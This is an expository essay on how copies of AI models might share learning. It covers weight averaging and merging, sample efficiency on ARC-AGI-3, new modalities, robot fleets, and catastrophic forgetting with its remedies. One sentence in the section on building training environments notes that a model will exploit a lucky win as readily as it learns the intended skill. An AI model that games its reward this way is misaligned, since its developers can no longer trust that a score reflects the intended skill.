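The simplest method is federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues at Google set out in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2017). A server sends the same weights to many devices, such as phones. Each device trains on its own data for several steps and sends back its new weights, which the server averages, giving more influence to devices with more data. If each device takes one step over all its data, this is the same as data-parallel training. With more steps,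 the devices communicate much less often, but each one spends longer moving towards what suits its own data. When McMahan and colleagues trained two small networks on different data from the same random weights, the average performed better than either network, but when the two started from different random weights, the average was much worse than both, because the networks had stored similar knowledge in different places.

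DiLoCo, a method that Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, adapts this idea to language models. Several groups of chips each train alone for about 500 steps. The system then averages their changes, and a second optimizer applies the average to the shared weights as if it were one large gradient. With eight groups, the model did as well as one trained in the ordinary way, with 500 times less communication. The method still worked when the groups trained on different kinds of text. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), Charles and colleagues found that a well-tuned version compared better with data-parallel training as models grew. Copies can evidently train separately for hundreds of updates without losing what they learned, provided they regularly return to common weights.

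Model merging goes further and combines models only once, after their training is over. In task arithmetic, a method from Ilharco and colleagues (2023), the developer subtracts the original weights from those of each fine-tuned model and adds the differences back to the original:

merged weights = original weights + λ × (change for task 1 + change for task 2 + …)

where λ is a scaling factor that the developer chooses by testing. Suppose a weight begins at 0.30. Learning bookkeeping moves it to 0.34, and learning tax moves it to 0.28. With λ at one half, the merged model has 0.31, and with λ at one it has 0.32. Neither is what either job called for. If each job changes mostly weights that the other leaves alone, such conflicts are rare and both skills survive. When Ilharco and colleagues merged eight image-recognition models, the result kept about nine tenths of the specialists' accuracy.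 The loss tends to grow as developers merge more tasks, and to shrink with larger and more capable original models.

A developer can avoid most of these conflicts by keeping the specialists' weights separate within one larger network. In FlexOlmo, which Shi and colleagues described in 2025, organisations that can't share their data each train an extra module alongside a frozen copy of a common public model. The combined network then selects which modules to use for each token. It scored 41% higher than the public model on average, and about 10% higher than earlier merging methods, but the network grows with every specialist added. A developer can also train one model on what the specialists write, much as DeepSeek trained its 2026 model on how teacher models would have continued its text. This works even if the specialists' weights are incompatible, but it requires another round of training.

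### The dispute over combining fine-tunes

Projections of shared learning often assume that whatever one copy learns can be added to the others. Sceptics reply that fine-tunes don't combine this way. Defenders answer that developers routinely combine them, because a fine-tune is a series of gradient updates, and the chips in any large training run already pool those. Many systems, including OpenAI Five, work even when some chips use a slightly old version of the model. Defenders therefore think the only question is how much efficiency is lost.

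The sceptics have a different kind of fine-tune in mind, in which copies in different jobs each specialise, whereas the chips in a training run all draw on the same mixture of data. A network has limited capacity and tends to learn first whatever most improves its predictions across all its training data. It will therefore learn thousands of small regularities in everyday language ahead of a fact that matters greatly to tax advisers but appears in one document in a million. A company may therefore get better results from separate specialist models. The weights of those models would differ, so an update computed for one may not help another.

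The defenders are right that a developer can keep copies in step, but the sceptics are right that copies left to specialise for months will lose some skill when merged. Averaging gradients computed from the same weights is exact. Averaging models that have trained separately for a few hundred updates works well, merging finished specialists usually loses some skill, and averaging networks that never had a common start fails.

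For most companies, merging is also unnecessary, because they can train one model centrally on text from all the copies. Bookkeeping and tax examples then appear in the same batch, and each update takes account of how the last one affected both. The capacity argument still applies, though it weakens as networks grow. Central training isn't possible when customers don't let their text leave their premises. Their copies can learn only on site, so the company must either merge the weights and accept the resulting losses, or leave each customer with its own specialist model.

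## How much experience a new skill or modality takes

Training one model centrally on text from all the copies benefits every copy, but the size of the benefit depends on how much the model learns from each example. A learner's progress is the amount of experience it gets multiplied by its sample efficiency, the skill it gains from each unit of experience. Steinhardt's figure of 2,500 years a day measures only the amount of experience. A model with 1,000 times a bookkeeper's experience but a thousandth of the bookkeeper's sample efficiency improves no faster than the bookkeeper.

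### Words heard and tokens read

A 13-year-old may have heard about 100 million words, according to *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), while Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens. At four tokens to three words, that is about 110,000 times as much language. (The paper puts the gap at three to four orders of magnitude, but its figures work out to five.) Other estimates for people range from less than 100 million words from infancy to maturity (*BabyBabelLM*, 2025) to about 350 million by college age (cited in *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models*, 2026). The higher estimate would lower the ratio to about 32,000.

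Taken literally, these ratios cancel almost all of the projected advantage. If a model needs 32,000 to 110,000 times as much text as a person to learn the same thing, a million copies together would learn about as fast as nine to thirty people.

But Llama 3 did not learn the same thing as a 13-year-old, since it also picked up law, chemistry, programming and several foreign languages. A fairer test gives a model only as much language as a child gets. The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, limits entrants to 100 million words of training text, or 10 million in its smaller track. *Baby Scale* (2026) went further and trained models on transcripts of what individual children heard between the ages of six months and three years. The models improved acceptably on grammar tests as the amount of text grew. They improved less on word meaning and knowledge of the world than models trained on synthetic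 text did, and the results varied a lot from one child's transcripts to another's.

We would expect that pattern if the transcripts leave out much of what a child learns from. A child who hears the word "cup" usually sees a cup, can reach for it, and gets a reaction after saying the word wrongly. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases* warns that comparing words with tokens may mislead for this reason. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) quotes the organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, who also list innate biases among the possible causes of human efficiency. Evolution shaped the child's brain before the first word, whereas a network starts from random weights. Part of pretraining may therefore do what evolution did for people, but nobody knows how large a part. For a company that wants its model to learn a new job, it is more useful to compare a trained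 model with an adult when both meet something unfamiliar.

### Unfamiliar games

The ARC Prize Foundation, which the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded, launched a benchmark for this comparison in March 2026. In ARC-AGI-3, a player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo and a click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The early levels of each game are easy, and in later ones the player has to combine what they have worked out so far. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, so a player has to rely on basic ideas such as objects, shapes and gravity.

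Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished. The score for a level is

level score = (h / a)²

where h is the number of actions that a roughly median successful tester needed and a is the number that the model needed. A model that takes twice as many actions as the tester gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Actions spent on finding out the rules count in full, so the score measures how much experience a player needs to learn the game.

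*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best of four leading models scored 0.5% on the benchmark at its launch. Scores have since risen to the human baseline. The September figures below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard setup | With provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 0.5% | – |
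| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December 2026) | 81.2% | – |

In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it gets long. These settings had already tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels. As it played, it wrote down each game's rules in its own shorthand.

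On games of this kind, then, the best models learn from as little experience as people do. But the score counts only actions, and *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that a model can do any amount of computation between moves without lowering its score. GPT-6 Astra's run with the adapter cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while people finish most of the games in a few minutes. Spending more on computation to make fewer mistakes may be worthwhile in an office job, where a wrong ledger entry can lose a customer.

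The comparison also leaves out what each player knew beforehand. The testers had a lifetime of experience with objects and games, and the models had been trained on trillions of tokens. The games used for scoring are private and differ from the public examples, which makes them hard to memorise, but developers don't publish whether they trained on similar games. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) adds that a model can match human efficiency without forming the same concepts, so its success may not carry over to the tasks where a person's would. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, called the September result impressive. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he says it is unknown how robust the ability is, and he expects many problems with open-ended work in the real world.

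The weights stay frozen during a game, so whatever the model learns about the game is held in the context window and is lost when that context is gone. Pretraining takes an enormous amount of text, but the resulting model can work out some new things from very little. Training a new skill into the weights still takes far more practice than picking it up in context.

### How developers add a skill

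Suppose a developer wants its next model to handle foreign invoices well. It first builds an environment consisting of a mock accounting system, thousands of invoices from invented suppliers, and a program that checks the model's entries against the correct ones. The model then practises on the invoices through reinforcement learning, attempting each one several times. Testers try the new checkpoint on invoices from suppliers left out of training and check that it hasn't become worse at other work. If it passes, the company releases it as a new version.

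According to *ARC-AGI-3*, this works only if the base model already knows enough about the field and the field allows an exact check of whether an answer is right. Such a check is possible for a total in a ledger but not for the tone of a letter to an angry supplier. Collecting the knowledge and building the checks is expensive, so developers start with the fields where they expect the investment to pay off. Patel takes this preparation as evidence that models can't learn on the job.

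The foundation's account of making its 135 games shows how much work is involved. Each game began as a written concept that the team reviewed, then became a prototype, and then went to human testers. Programs pressed keys at random for up to a million steps to find crashes and levels that a player could win by luck. A training environment needs the same checks, because a model will learn to exploit a lucky win as readily as it learns the intended skill.

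Developers can save labour by having a model write the practice tasks. The model generates tasks and attempts them, a program checks the answers, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning behind the correct ones. Repeating this can produce millions of tasks, so many that the model seldom meets anything new in the field. The foundation believes that something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, whether or not developers intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's usual colour for each number, although the instructions did not mention colours. A high score in a field that training has covered this way is weak evidence of how quickly the model would learn a different one.

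Developers seldom publish what an environment costs or how many attempts a skill took. In the Tencent experiment on competition mathematics, the model needed about 123,000 attempts on 4,853 problems, or about 25 per problem. A student doing ten problems a day would take 34 years to make that many attempts, and the model could already do some competition mathematics when it started. OpenAI Five practiced far more, playing 45,000 years of Dota 2, because its network started untrained.

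A developer can justify this much practice because, as Greenblatt noted, every copy of the model gets the skill. It is harder to justify for a skill that few customers need, such as knowing the habits of one German supplier, and harder still when no program can generate the practice.

### Genomes, stars and other unfamiliar data

A modality is a kind of data, such as text, images or sound. Steinhardt predicted that by 2030 developers would train large models on unusual modalities, including molecular structures, network traffic, astronomical images and brain scans. He expected developers to run short of text while telescopes and gene sequencers produced vast amounts of other data, and he thought customers would pay for models that could explain a protein in words. A model trained this way might understand stars and genes much better than people do but still struggle with simple physical tasks.

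Strong models now exist for some of these kinds of data, mostly as separate specialised systems. In 2025 the Arc Institute, which is unrelated to the ARC Prize, released Evo 2, a model trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA. Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome predicts how changes in DNA affect the activity of genes. Astronomers have AION-1 and AstroPT, which learn from several kinds of observation. Researchers have also built narrower models, such as BrainLM for scans of brain activity and ET-BERT for classifying encrypted network traffic.

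General-purpose models accept images, so an astronomer can show one a plot, but this works poorly for specialised data. *The Great Chat in the Sky* (2026) tested five of them on spectra, which show how much light an object gives off at each wavelength. The models described plots of the spectra, and a separate model used the descriptions to classify each object as a galaxy or a quasar, the bright centre of a distant galaxy. Accuracy ranged from 51% to 73%, where guessing would give 50%. All five were open models with 9 to 31 billion weights, so the largest commercial models may do better.

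The same paper shows how researchers attach a new modality. They start with an encoder, a network that already turns raw observations into lists of numbers. The team used AION-1 for images and spectra. A smaller network, the projector, converts those numbers into a form the language model can process like tokens. Training the projector requires observations paired with matching text. The team looked for published papers that mentioned each object and had Google's Gemini write captions from the papers, catalogue data and pictures of the observations. They first trained only the connecting parts, then also fine-tuned the language model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen with 9 billion weights, through an adapter.

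This took only 2,399 examples of galaxies and other objects with images, 2,047 spectra and 987 exploding stars. The resulting system, AstroBridge, distinguished quasars from galaxies with 91.5% accuracy, compared with 69.0% for the same language model looking at plots. It also chose the right range for an object's redshift, a measure of its distance, 90.3% of the time, compared with 42.3%. It did less well at classifying exploding stars by how their brightness changed. Its accuracy was 77%, while always answering with the most common type would have scored 68%. It also did poorly at identifying galaxy shapes.

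*Sample-efficient Integration of New Modalities into Large Language Models* (İnce, Martins and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of pairs needed further by training a network on images, sound and video to produce projectors for modalities it had never seen. With 32 paired examples, the network could adapt a language model to satellite images, images of galaxies, motion-sensor data or molecules. In one comparison, training a projector from scratch took 64 times as many examples, about 2,000, to reach the same accuracy.

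These small numbers count only the data needed for the connection, since the encoder had already learned to interpret its input from a much larger collection. A modality without a good encoder would need such a collection first. A company may also decide not to connect a modality at all, because a general-purpose agent can run a specialised model as a tool and read its output. So far Steinhardt's forecast has come true more for specialised models than for general-purpose ones, though developers disclose little about their training data and the forecast has more than three years left.

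### Robots

Steinhardt expected physical skills to arrive later than digital ones, because data from the physical world costs much more to collect. A robot also can't practise faster than real objects move. If packing a phone into its box takes two to three minutes, one robot can make at most 20 to 30 attempts an hour, and fewer if someone has to empty the box between attempts. More practice per hour requires more robots.

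*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes an experiment in which up to 96 two-armed robots pooled what they learned. The tasks were arranging flowers, folding a T-shirt, plugging in a charger, assembling a stool, and packing a phone with its accessories. For each task, the researchers trained a shared network on human demonstrations, then on corrections from people who took over when a robot went wrong. After that, the robots practised without such help, and operators only marked each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the scene.

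The network learned by imitating successful attempts, and failures determined which parts of those attempts it trained on most. When a robot failed, the system took about three seconds of camera images and joint positions from just before the end of the attempt. It searched the whole fleet's successes for similar moments and used those more often in training. If one robot fumbled with a charger, the network could then train more on another robot's success at the same step. The robots received new weights as training went on.

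The researchers then tested each network 120 times on two robots not used in the practice. Average success over the five tasks rose from 81.0% to 97.3%, about 17 percentage points higher than people achieved when steering the robots by remote control. For phone packing, which had the largest fleet, practice with 96 robots raised success from 79.2% to 98.3%.

Larger fleets generally did better. The network failed 16 of the 120 packing trials after practice with 16 robots, and two after practice with 96. But each robot practised for the same length of time, so the larger fleet also had six times as much experience. The experiment doesn't show whether 16 robots could have matched it by practising six times as long. *SOP* (2026) measured speed more directly, with one, two and four robots practising for up to three hours, and found that the time to reach a given level of skill was roughly inversely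 proportional to the number of robots.

Pooling could also make the network worse. With eight robots, the network ended below its starting level on stool assembly and phone packing, perhaps because there were too few robots to produce successes matching every kind of failure. With 16 robots, the pooled experience helped when the system searched it for relevant successes. When the researchers turned off that search and sampled all successes equally, success at phone packing fell from its starting level of 79.2% to 64.2%.

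The method saves expert labour, but someone still has to judge every attempt and reset every table, and that work grows with the number of robots. Each network learned only one task. At two to three minutes an attempt, 96 robots could make at most 1,900 to 2,900 attempts an hour. They would need three to four hours to collect 8,192 attempts, the largest batch that Tencent's mathematics model used without waste.

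### Practice before a harder task

A learner becomes more efficient if it can combine old skills in new ways. *EmbodiedCLBench* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this with AI agents in a simulated home. At each step the agent sees an image and chooses from a list of actions, such as walking to a lamp or picking up a cup. It first practises two basic tasks, such as putting a cup on a table. Then it attempts an advanced task that combines elements of several basic ones, such as tidying a room. It can take at most three more steps than the shortest solution.

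The test covered two models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Qwen3.8-Flash, each in four harnesses. Without practice, they completed 3% to 12% of the advanced tasks. They completed 16% to 52% with the full record of their practice kept in context, and 22% to 38% with only a written summary of what they had learned. Neither method was consistently better.

Nearly all of the gain came from the first practice task. In a further experiment with Qwen3.8-Flash, practicing on one basic task raised the success rate from 8–10% to 28–40%, and practicing on up to six brought no consistent further improvement. After practice, the agents chose far fewer actions that the simulator would not allow, such as using an object before walking up to it. This suggests that agents may learn how the simulator works from one task and learn little more about it from the next five.

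A person who tidied six rooms would probably also get better at planning the work. Huang and colleagues conclude that current agents can't learn enough new from additional practice, and this evidence suggests that more experience would not have helped them. But the weights stayed fixed throughout, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on the same practice tasks would have kept improving the result.

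## Why training on new experience erases old abilities

Training the agents on those practice tasks might have made them better at tidying rooms, but it could also have made them worse at other work. A network that trains only on new material tends to lose abilities it had before. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this problem, known as catastrophic forgetting, in 1989, and *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (2026) still lists it as a persistent challenge for developers who fine-tune a model on one task after another. Shared learning spreads the loss to every copy, because they all receive the same new weights. For example, an update that teaches a million copies to read German invoices could also make all of them worse at arithmetic.

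### One weight and two tax rates

Suppose a model works out the tax on an invoice by multiplying the net amount by a single weight, w. It first trains on British invoices taxed at 20%, so w settles at 0.20. The developer then trains it only on German invoices for books, which are taxed at 7%. If each update closes half of the remaining gap, w moves to 0.135, then to 0.1025, and after ten updates it is 0.0701. The model now gets German books right, but for a British invoice of £100 net it gives a tax of £7.01 instead of £20.

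Each of those updates correctly reduced the error on its batch, but no batch included a British invoice, which would have pushed w back.

A single weight can't fit both rates. Real networks have billions of weights, but extra weights alone do not solve the problem. Suppose the model has a second weight, v, that it adds to w only when the invoice is German. Setting w to 0.20 and v to −0.13 would give the right tax in both countries. Training on German invoices alone does not find this solution, because both weights affect a German invoice equally and every update changes them by the same amount.

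| Training on German invoices | w | v | Tax on 100, British (correct: 20) | Tax on 100, German (correct: 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before it starts | 0.20 | 0 | 20.00 | 20.00 |
| German invoices only | 0.135 | −0.065 | 13.50 | 7.00 |
| With British invoices mixed in | 0.20 | −0.13 | 20.00 | 7.00 |

The model could represent both rates, but training still shifted its answers on British invoices by half the difference between the two, because nothing in the new data showed that w mattered for something else.

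### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

Stability is a network's ability to keep what it has learned, and plasticity is its ability to learn something new. Increasing one often reduces the other. A network with frozen weights forgets nothing but can't learn, while large updates teach new material quickly but overwrite more of the old. This trade-off is unavoidable when a model has only one weight for two tax rates, but when it has two weights, the trade-off comes from the training method, so a better method can remove it.

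A network can also lose plasticity, which is its ability to learn new things. A tax model that has forgotten its earlier training charges the wrong rate in Britain after learning the German one, whereas a model that has lost plasticity would keep charging 20% on German books however many German invoices it saw.

In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, published in *Nature* in 2024, Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues at the University of Alberta showed that a network trained on many tasks in sequence can get worse at learning new ones. They trained an image-recognition network on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of object apart in photographs, and tested it only on the current pair. The network reached 89% accuracy on an early task but only 77% on the 2,000th, about as good as a network with no hidden layers. Many of its units had stopped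 responding to almost any input, and its weights had grown large, which makes further changes slow.

Their remedy, continual backpropagation, adds one step to ordinary training. The software keeps a running estimate of how much each hidden unit contributes to the next layer. At intervals, it gives a very small share of the least useful units new random input weights, much like those the network started with. It sets their output weights to zero so that the replacement does not disturb the network's predictions. New units can't be replaced until they have had time to become useful. Networks trained this way kept learning new pairs.

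Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for the same problem in language models with 5 million to 314 million weights. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After every cycle, they trained a new copy of the model on Vietnamese and measured how fast it learned. Training on the other languages at first helped the larger models learn Vietnamese, but eventually every model began to learn it more slowly. The decline started after the first cycle in the two smallest models and after the seventh in a model with 83 million weights. It also appeared when they mixed the languages throughout training, so abrupt changes of task are not the only cause.

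Seven cycles are 280 billion tokens, or about 3,400 for each of the model's 83 million weights. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash trained on far fewer, about 82 per weight. But Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that the onset comes later in larger models by less than in proportion to their size, so larger models may reach it after fewer tokens per weight. We can't tell from their results where the threshold lies for a model thousands of times larger.

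### Replaying old material

Mixing British invoices into the German training is an example of replay. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, write the objective as

total loss = loss on new material + λ × loss on old material

where λ sets how much the old material counts. In their experiments, it worked best to define the second loss as the distance between the model's current predictions on old text and its predictions before the new training began. The model then has no reason to learn anything further from the old text. It only has to keep treating it the same way.

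The old text doesn't have to be real, because a language model can write text that resembles what it trained on. Marek and colleagues gave a Llama model with 1 billion weights only the marker that opens a document, and it produced the start of a medical abstract, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code. They then trained the model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing chips. Ordinary fine-tuning improved its Verilog but lowered its scores on science and general knowledge. When they added replay text that the model had written itself, it learned Verilog with almost no drop in those scores.

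Replay fails when the model has no spare capacity. A network with 6 million weights trained on 17,000 tokens per weight could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English, while one trained on 20 tokens per weight improved its Spanish and kept its English. In tokens per weight, DeepSeek's model is much closer to the second network, although the models differ greatly in size.

The main drawback of rehearsing old material is the extra computation. If half of every batch is old material, each new example takes twice as much computation. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) add in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* that the amount to rehearse grows with the model's experience. A modern model is also trained in several stages, and text that preserves its general knowledge may not preserve its tendency to follow instructions.

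### Protecting particular weights

A developer can also leave out the old material and discourage changes to the weights that matter most for it. Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the best-known version in 2017, under the name elastic weight consolidation. It minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) × Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

where L_B is the loss on the new task, θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θ*ᵢ is its value after the old task. Fᵢ, the weight's Fisher information, estimates how much the old predictions would change if that weight moved. In the tax example, F is zero for v, because no British invoice depends on it, and positive for w. The penalty therefore holds w at 0.20 and lets v do all the moving, which gives the correct answer in both countries without a single British invoice.

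In a large network, the estimate is much cruder. The formula treats each weight separately, although a change to one may matter only in combination with a change to another. The developer also has to store two extra numbers for every weight. And as tasks accumulate, more weights become important to at least one of them, so the penalties leave the network less freedom to learn new tasks.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is the usual way to build the adapters that some firms train for a single customer. It freezes a matrix of weights W and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, B and A, so the layer uses W + BA. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a typical adapter has about 131,000 new weights, compared with 16.8 million in W. A developer who keeps the adapter separate can switch it off and get the old model back exactly, but then the model loses the new skill, and the system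 has to choose the right adapter for each request. If the developer merges the adapter into W so that every copy always has the skill, the new training interferes with old abilities again.

An adapter's small size limits what it can hold, and the evidence that it reduces forgetting is mixed. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman and colleagues, 2024) found that LoRA caused less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning. But when Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a 205-million-weight model on mathematics, LoRA learned less and forgot more than ordinary fine-tuning.

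Lin and colleagues limited the damage by changing very few weights at a time. They replaced one layer of a 1.3-billion-weight model with a table of a million memory slots, and each token reads only about a hundred of them. Before each update, the software compares how much the new material and ordinary web text use each slot. It ranks the slots with a formula from search engines that favours words common in one document and rare in others, and changes only the top 500. Slots that help with grammar or general knowledge stay unchanged. In the tax example, this rule would pick v, because German invoices use it and British ones don't.

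The model trained on 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, with 64 paraphrases of a single fact in each batch. Sparse updates raised its score on questions about those facts above 0.7 out of 1. An ordinary model that had learned almost nothing from the training scored 0.36. Sparse updates also lowered the model's score on a separate set of general questions by 11%, compared with 71% for LoRA and 89% for ordinary fine-tuning.

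A search tool could have looked up these facts, and Lin and colleagues say the method still needs tests on larger models and on skills such as coding. It also works only on models with memory slots. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) describes a way to add these slots to already trained models, again with little forgetting.

### Learning from the model's own answers

In ordinary fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate text that someone else wrote. If an expert's answer begins "The total is" where the model would have written "This comes to", training pushes the model towards the expert's phrase, even though its own was just as good. Thousands of these updates change the weights without teaching the model anything useful. On-policy training avoids many of them because it corrects only answers the model wrote itself. Reinforcement learning works this way, but it needs a score for every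 attempt.

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that doesn't need the score when an expert's worked example is available. The same model plays two roles. As the student, it receives only the question and writes an answer. As the teacher, it receives the question and the expert's example, and computes its own probabilities for each token of the student's answer. An update then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. By the end of training, the student no longer needs the example in its context window to do what the example had made possible.

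The method was tested on Qwen2.5, an Alibaba model with 7 billion weights. The model's old abilities were measured by its average score on six standard tests of reasoning, knowledge, coding and following instructions, which was 65.5 before training.

| New skill | Score before | After ordinary fine-tuning: new skill / old abilities | After self-distillation: new skill / old abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
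| Chemistry questions | 32.1 | 66.2 / 53.4 | 70.2 / 64.5 |
| Choosing software tools | 42.9 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 70.6 / 65.4 |
| Medical questions | 30.1 | 35.5 / 60.2 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

Self-distillation taught all three skills better and lowered the average score on old abilities by at most one point. When the model learned the three skills in sequence, it kept the earlier ones. Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long. Its results also depend on how well the model learns from an example in its context. On the chemistry questions, self-distillation did worse than ordinary fine-tuning in a model with 3 billion weights, but better by four points at 7 billion and seven points at 14 billion.

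Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) got much worse results with a related method in *Denser ≠ Better*. They trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, in that order. They compared self-distillation, in which the teacher sees feedback on the answer, with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that scores several attempts and favours the better ones. After the mathematics stage, the self-distilled model solved 56% of competition problems, compared with 45% for the GRPO model and 33% before training. By the end, the self-distilled model had fallen back to 34%, and its score for tool use had dropped from 49% to 10%. In another version, where the teacher's weights followed the student's more closely, the model collapsed after the third stage. The GRPO model finished above its starting level in every category.

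Wang and colleagues trace the difference to how much of the model's behavior each method tries to change. GRPO gives one score for a whole answer, while self-distillation sets a target for every token, so the student also copies the teacher's formatting habits and mistakes. If the teacher then takes its weights from the student, those mistakes feed back into the next round of training.

This doesn't refute Shenfeld's result, since the teachers saw different material and the tasks differed. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) also finds that self-distillation preserves earlier tasks that ordinary fine-tuning erases, and offers a theory of why. But *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) examines failures in models that reason at length. In these models, guidance on every token can suppress the points where the model would have considered an alternative. A company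 that wanted to use self-distillation every day would have to know in advance which of these cases its data resembled. For now, reinforcement learning looks safer when the work can be scored, and self-distillation is promising but easy to get wrong when it can't.

### Training data the model writes for itself

The methods so far rely on new material that somebody has already prepared. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduces SEAL, in which the model prepares the material itself. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", usually a list of the passage's implications, and the software fine-tunes the model on this text. Reinforcement learning improves the self-edits. The model tries several for each passage, and training favours the one that leads to the best answers after fine-tuning.

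In the test, a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model answered questions about encyclopedia passages without access to the text. Training on the passage itself raised its accuracy only from 32.7% to 33.5%. Training on self-edits raised it to 47.0%, slightly more than training on text written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model from OpenAI. When the model trained on 200 passages together, its accuracy was 43.8%.

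SEAL does nothing to prevent forgetting. Zweiger and colleagues applied eight self-edits in sequence and found that accuracy on the earlier passages declined gradually but didn't collapse. They didn't report what happened to the model's general abilities. Learning to write good self-edits also takes a lot of compute, since each attempt requires fine-tuning and testing a model, which took 30 to 45 seconds even at this size.

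### Weights that change during a task

Test-time training avoids permanent damage by making the changes temporary. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025), a model updates some of its weights as it reads a long document. About every thousand tokens, it measures its prediction error on them and takes a gradient step to reduce it. Only the last quarter of the layers change, and each of these also has a fixed part that holds knowledge from pretraining. Pretraining also differs from the usual kind because it optimizes the starting weights so that these steps improve the model's predictions.

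With 3 billion weights and a 128,000-token document, the model predicted text slightly better than one that looks back at every earlier token, and it ran 2.7 times as fast. But it compresses a document into its weights only while working on it, then returns to its starting weights for the next one, and no other copy benefits. Keeping the changes would bring back forgetting. It would also raise the cost of serving customers, because chips handle many users' requests together most cheaply when they all use identical weights.

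### Long sequences of updates

A model that learned from its users every day would go through hundreds of updates a year. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, tested a much easier case. They taught a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model twenty invented facts, such as that a certain metal melts when it gets cold. They taught the facts one at a time and merged the changes into the weights after each one. At the end they asked the model about the first nineteen, including questions that required applying a fact or combining it with something else.

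| Training for each fact | Correct answers about earlier facts |
|---|---|
| The same statement, repeated in two formats | 1% |
| Self-distillation on answers the teacher wrote | 13% |
| Self-distillation on the student's own answers | 27–31% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on 24 varied examples | 46% |

Training on the model's own answers again preserved more than training on the teacher's answers, but here ordinary fine-tuning on varied examples did better than both. Forcing the changes for different facts into separate directions made little difference.

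Whether the model retained a fact depended on how it learned later facts. In a further experiment, O'Neill and colleagues taught the model one fact and then ten more. It later answered 8–9% of questions about the first fact if the ten came as repeated statements, and 44–48% if they came as varied examples. How the model learned the first fact had no clear effect. A company that trains its model on corrections therefore can't protect a lesson by teaching it carefully if later updates are careless. The bookkeeper's remark about a German supplier is a single statement, so someone, or the model itself, would have to turn it into many varied examples before training.

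Some of the forgotten knowledge remained in the model. Even when the model now failed every question about a fact it had been trained on as repeated statements, it still gave the original statement a higher probability than before it had learned the fact, typically keeping about 69% of the increase. The model had lost more of its ability to use these facts than of the facts themselves, which suggests that a better method might recover some of what seems erased.

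*In-Cell Learning* (2026) reports a similar result for larger updates. The model learned four sets of 500 facts in sequence, and after the fourth it recalled 31% as much of the first set as it had originally. The method confines its changes to a limited space within the weights, and each update used about 17.5% of the space that remained. At that rate, twelve daily updates would use up 90% of the space, unless the developer regularly consolidated what the model had learned. All four sets came from the same generator, so this was a mild test compared with moving from bookkeeping to tax law.

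None of these experiments shows a method working over a long sequence at frontier scale. The largest model tested has 14 billion weights, about a fortieth as many as DeepSeek's. The longest sequence learned with little forgetting is Lin's thousand facts, in a model a tenth the size of the 14-billion-weight one. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (October 2026) still finds that with current methods, a model learning something new loses some of its old abilities or needs extra data, computation or model components.

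### Whether forgetting is "totally curable"

Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is much more confident. In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. He thinks the separate term "continual learning" is a sign that the field has gone wrong, since people and animals have no special learning phase. He and Javed, his former student, have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience.

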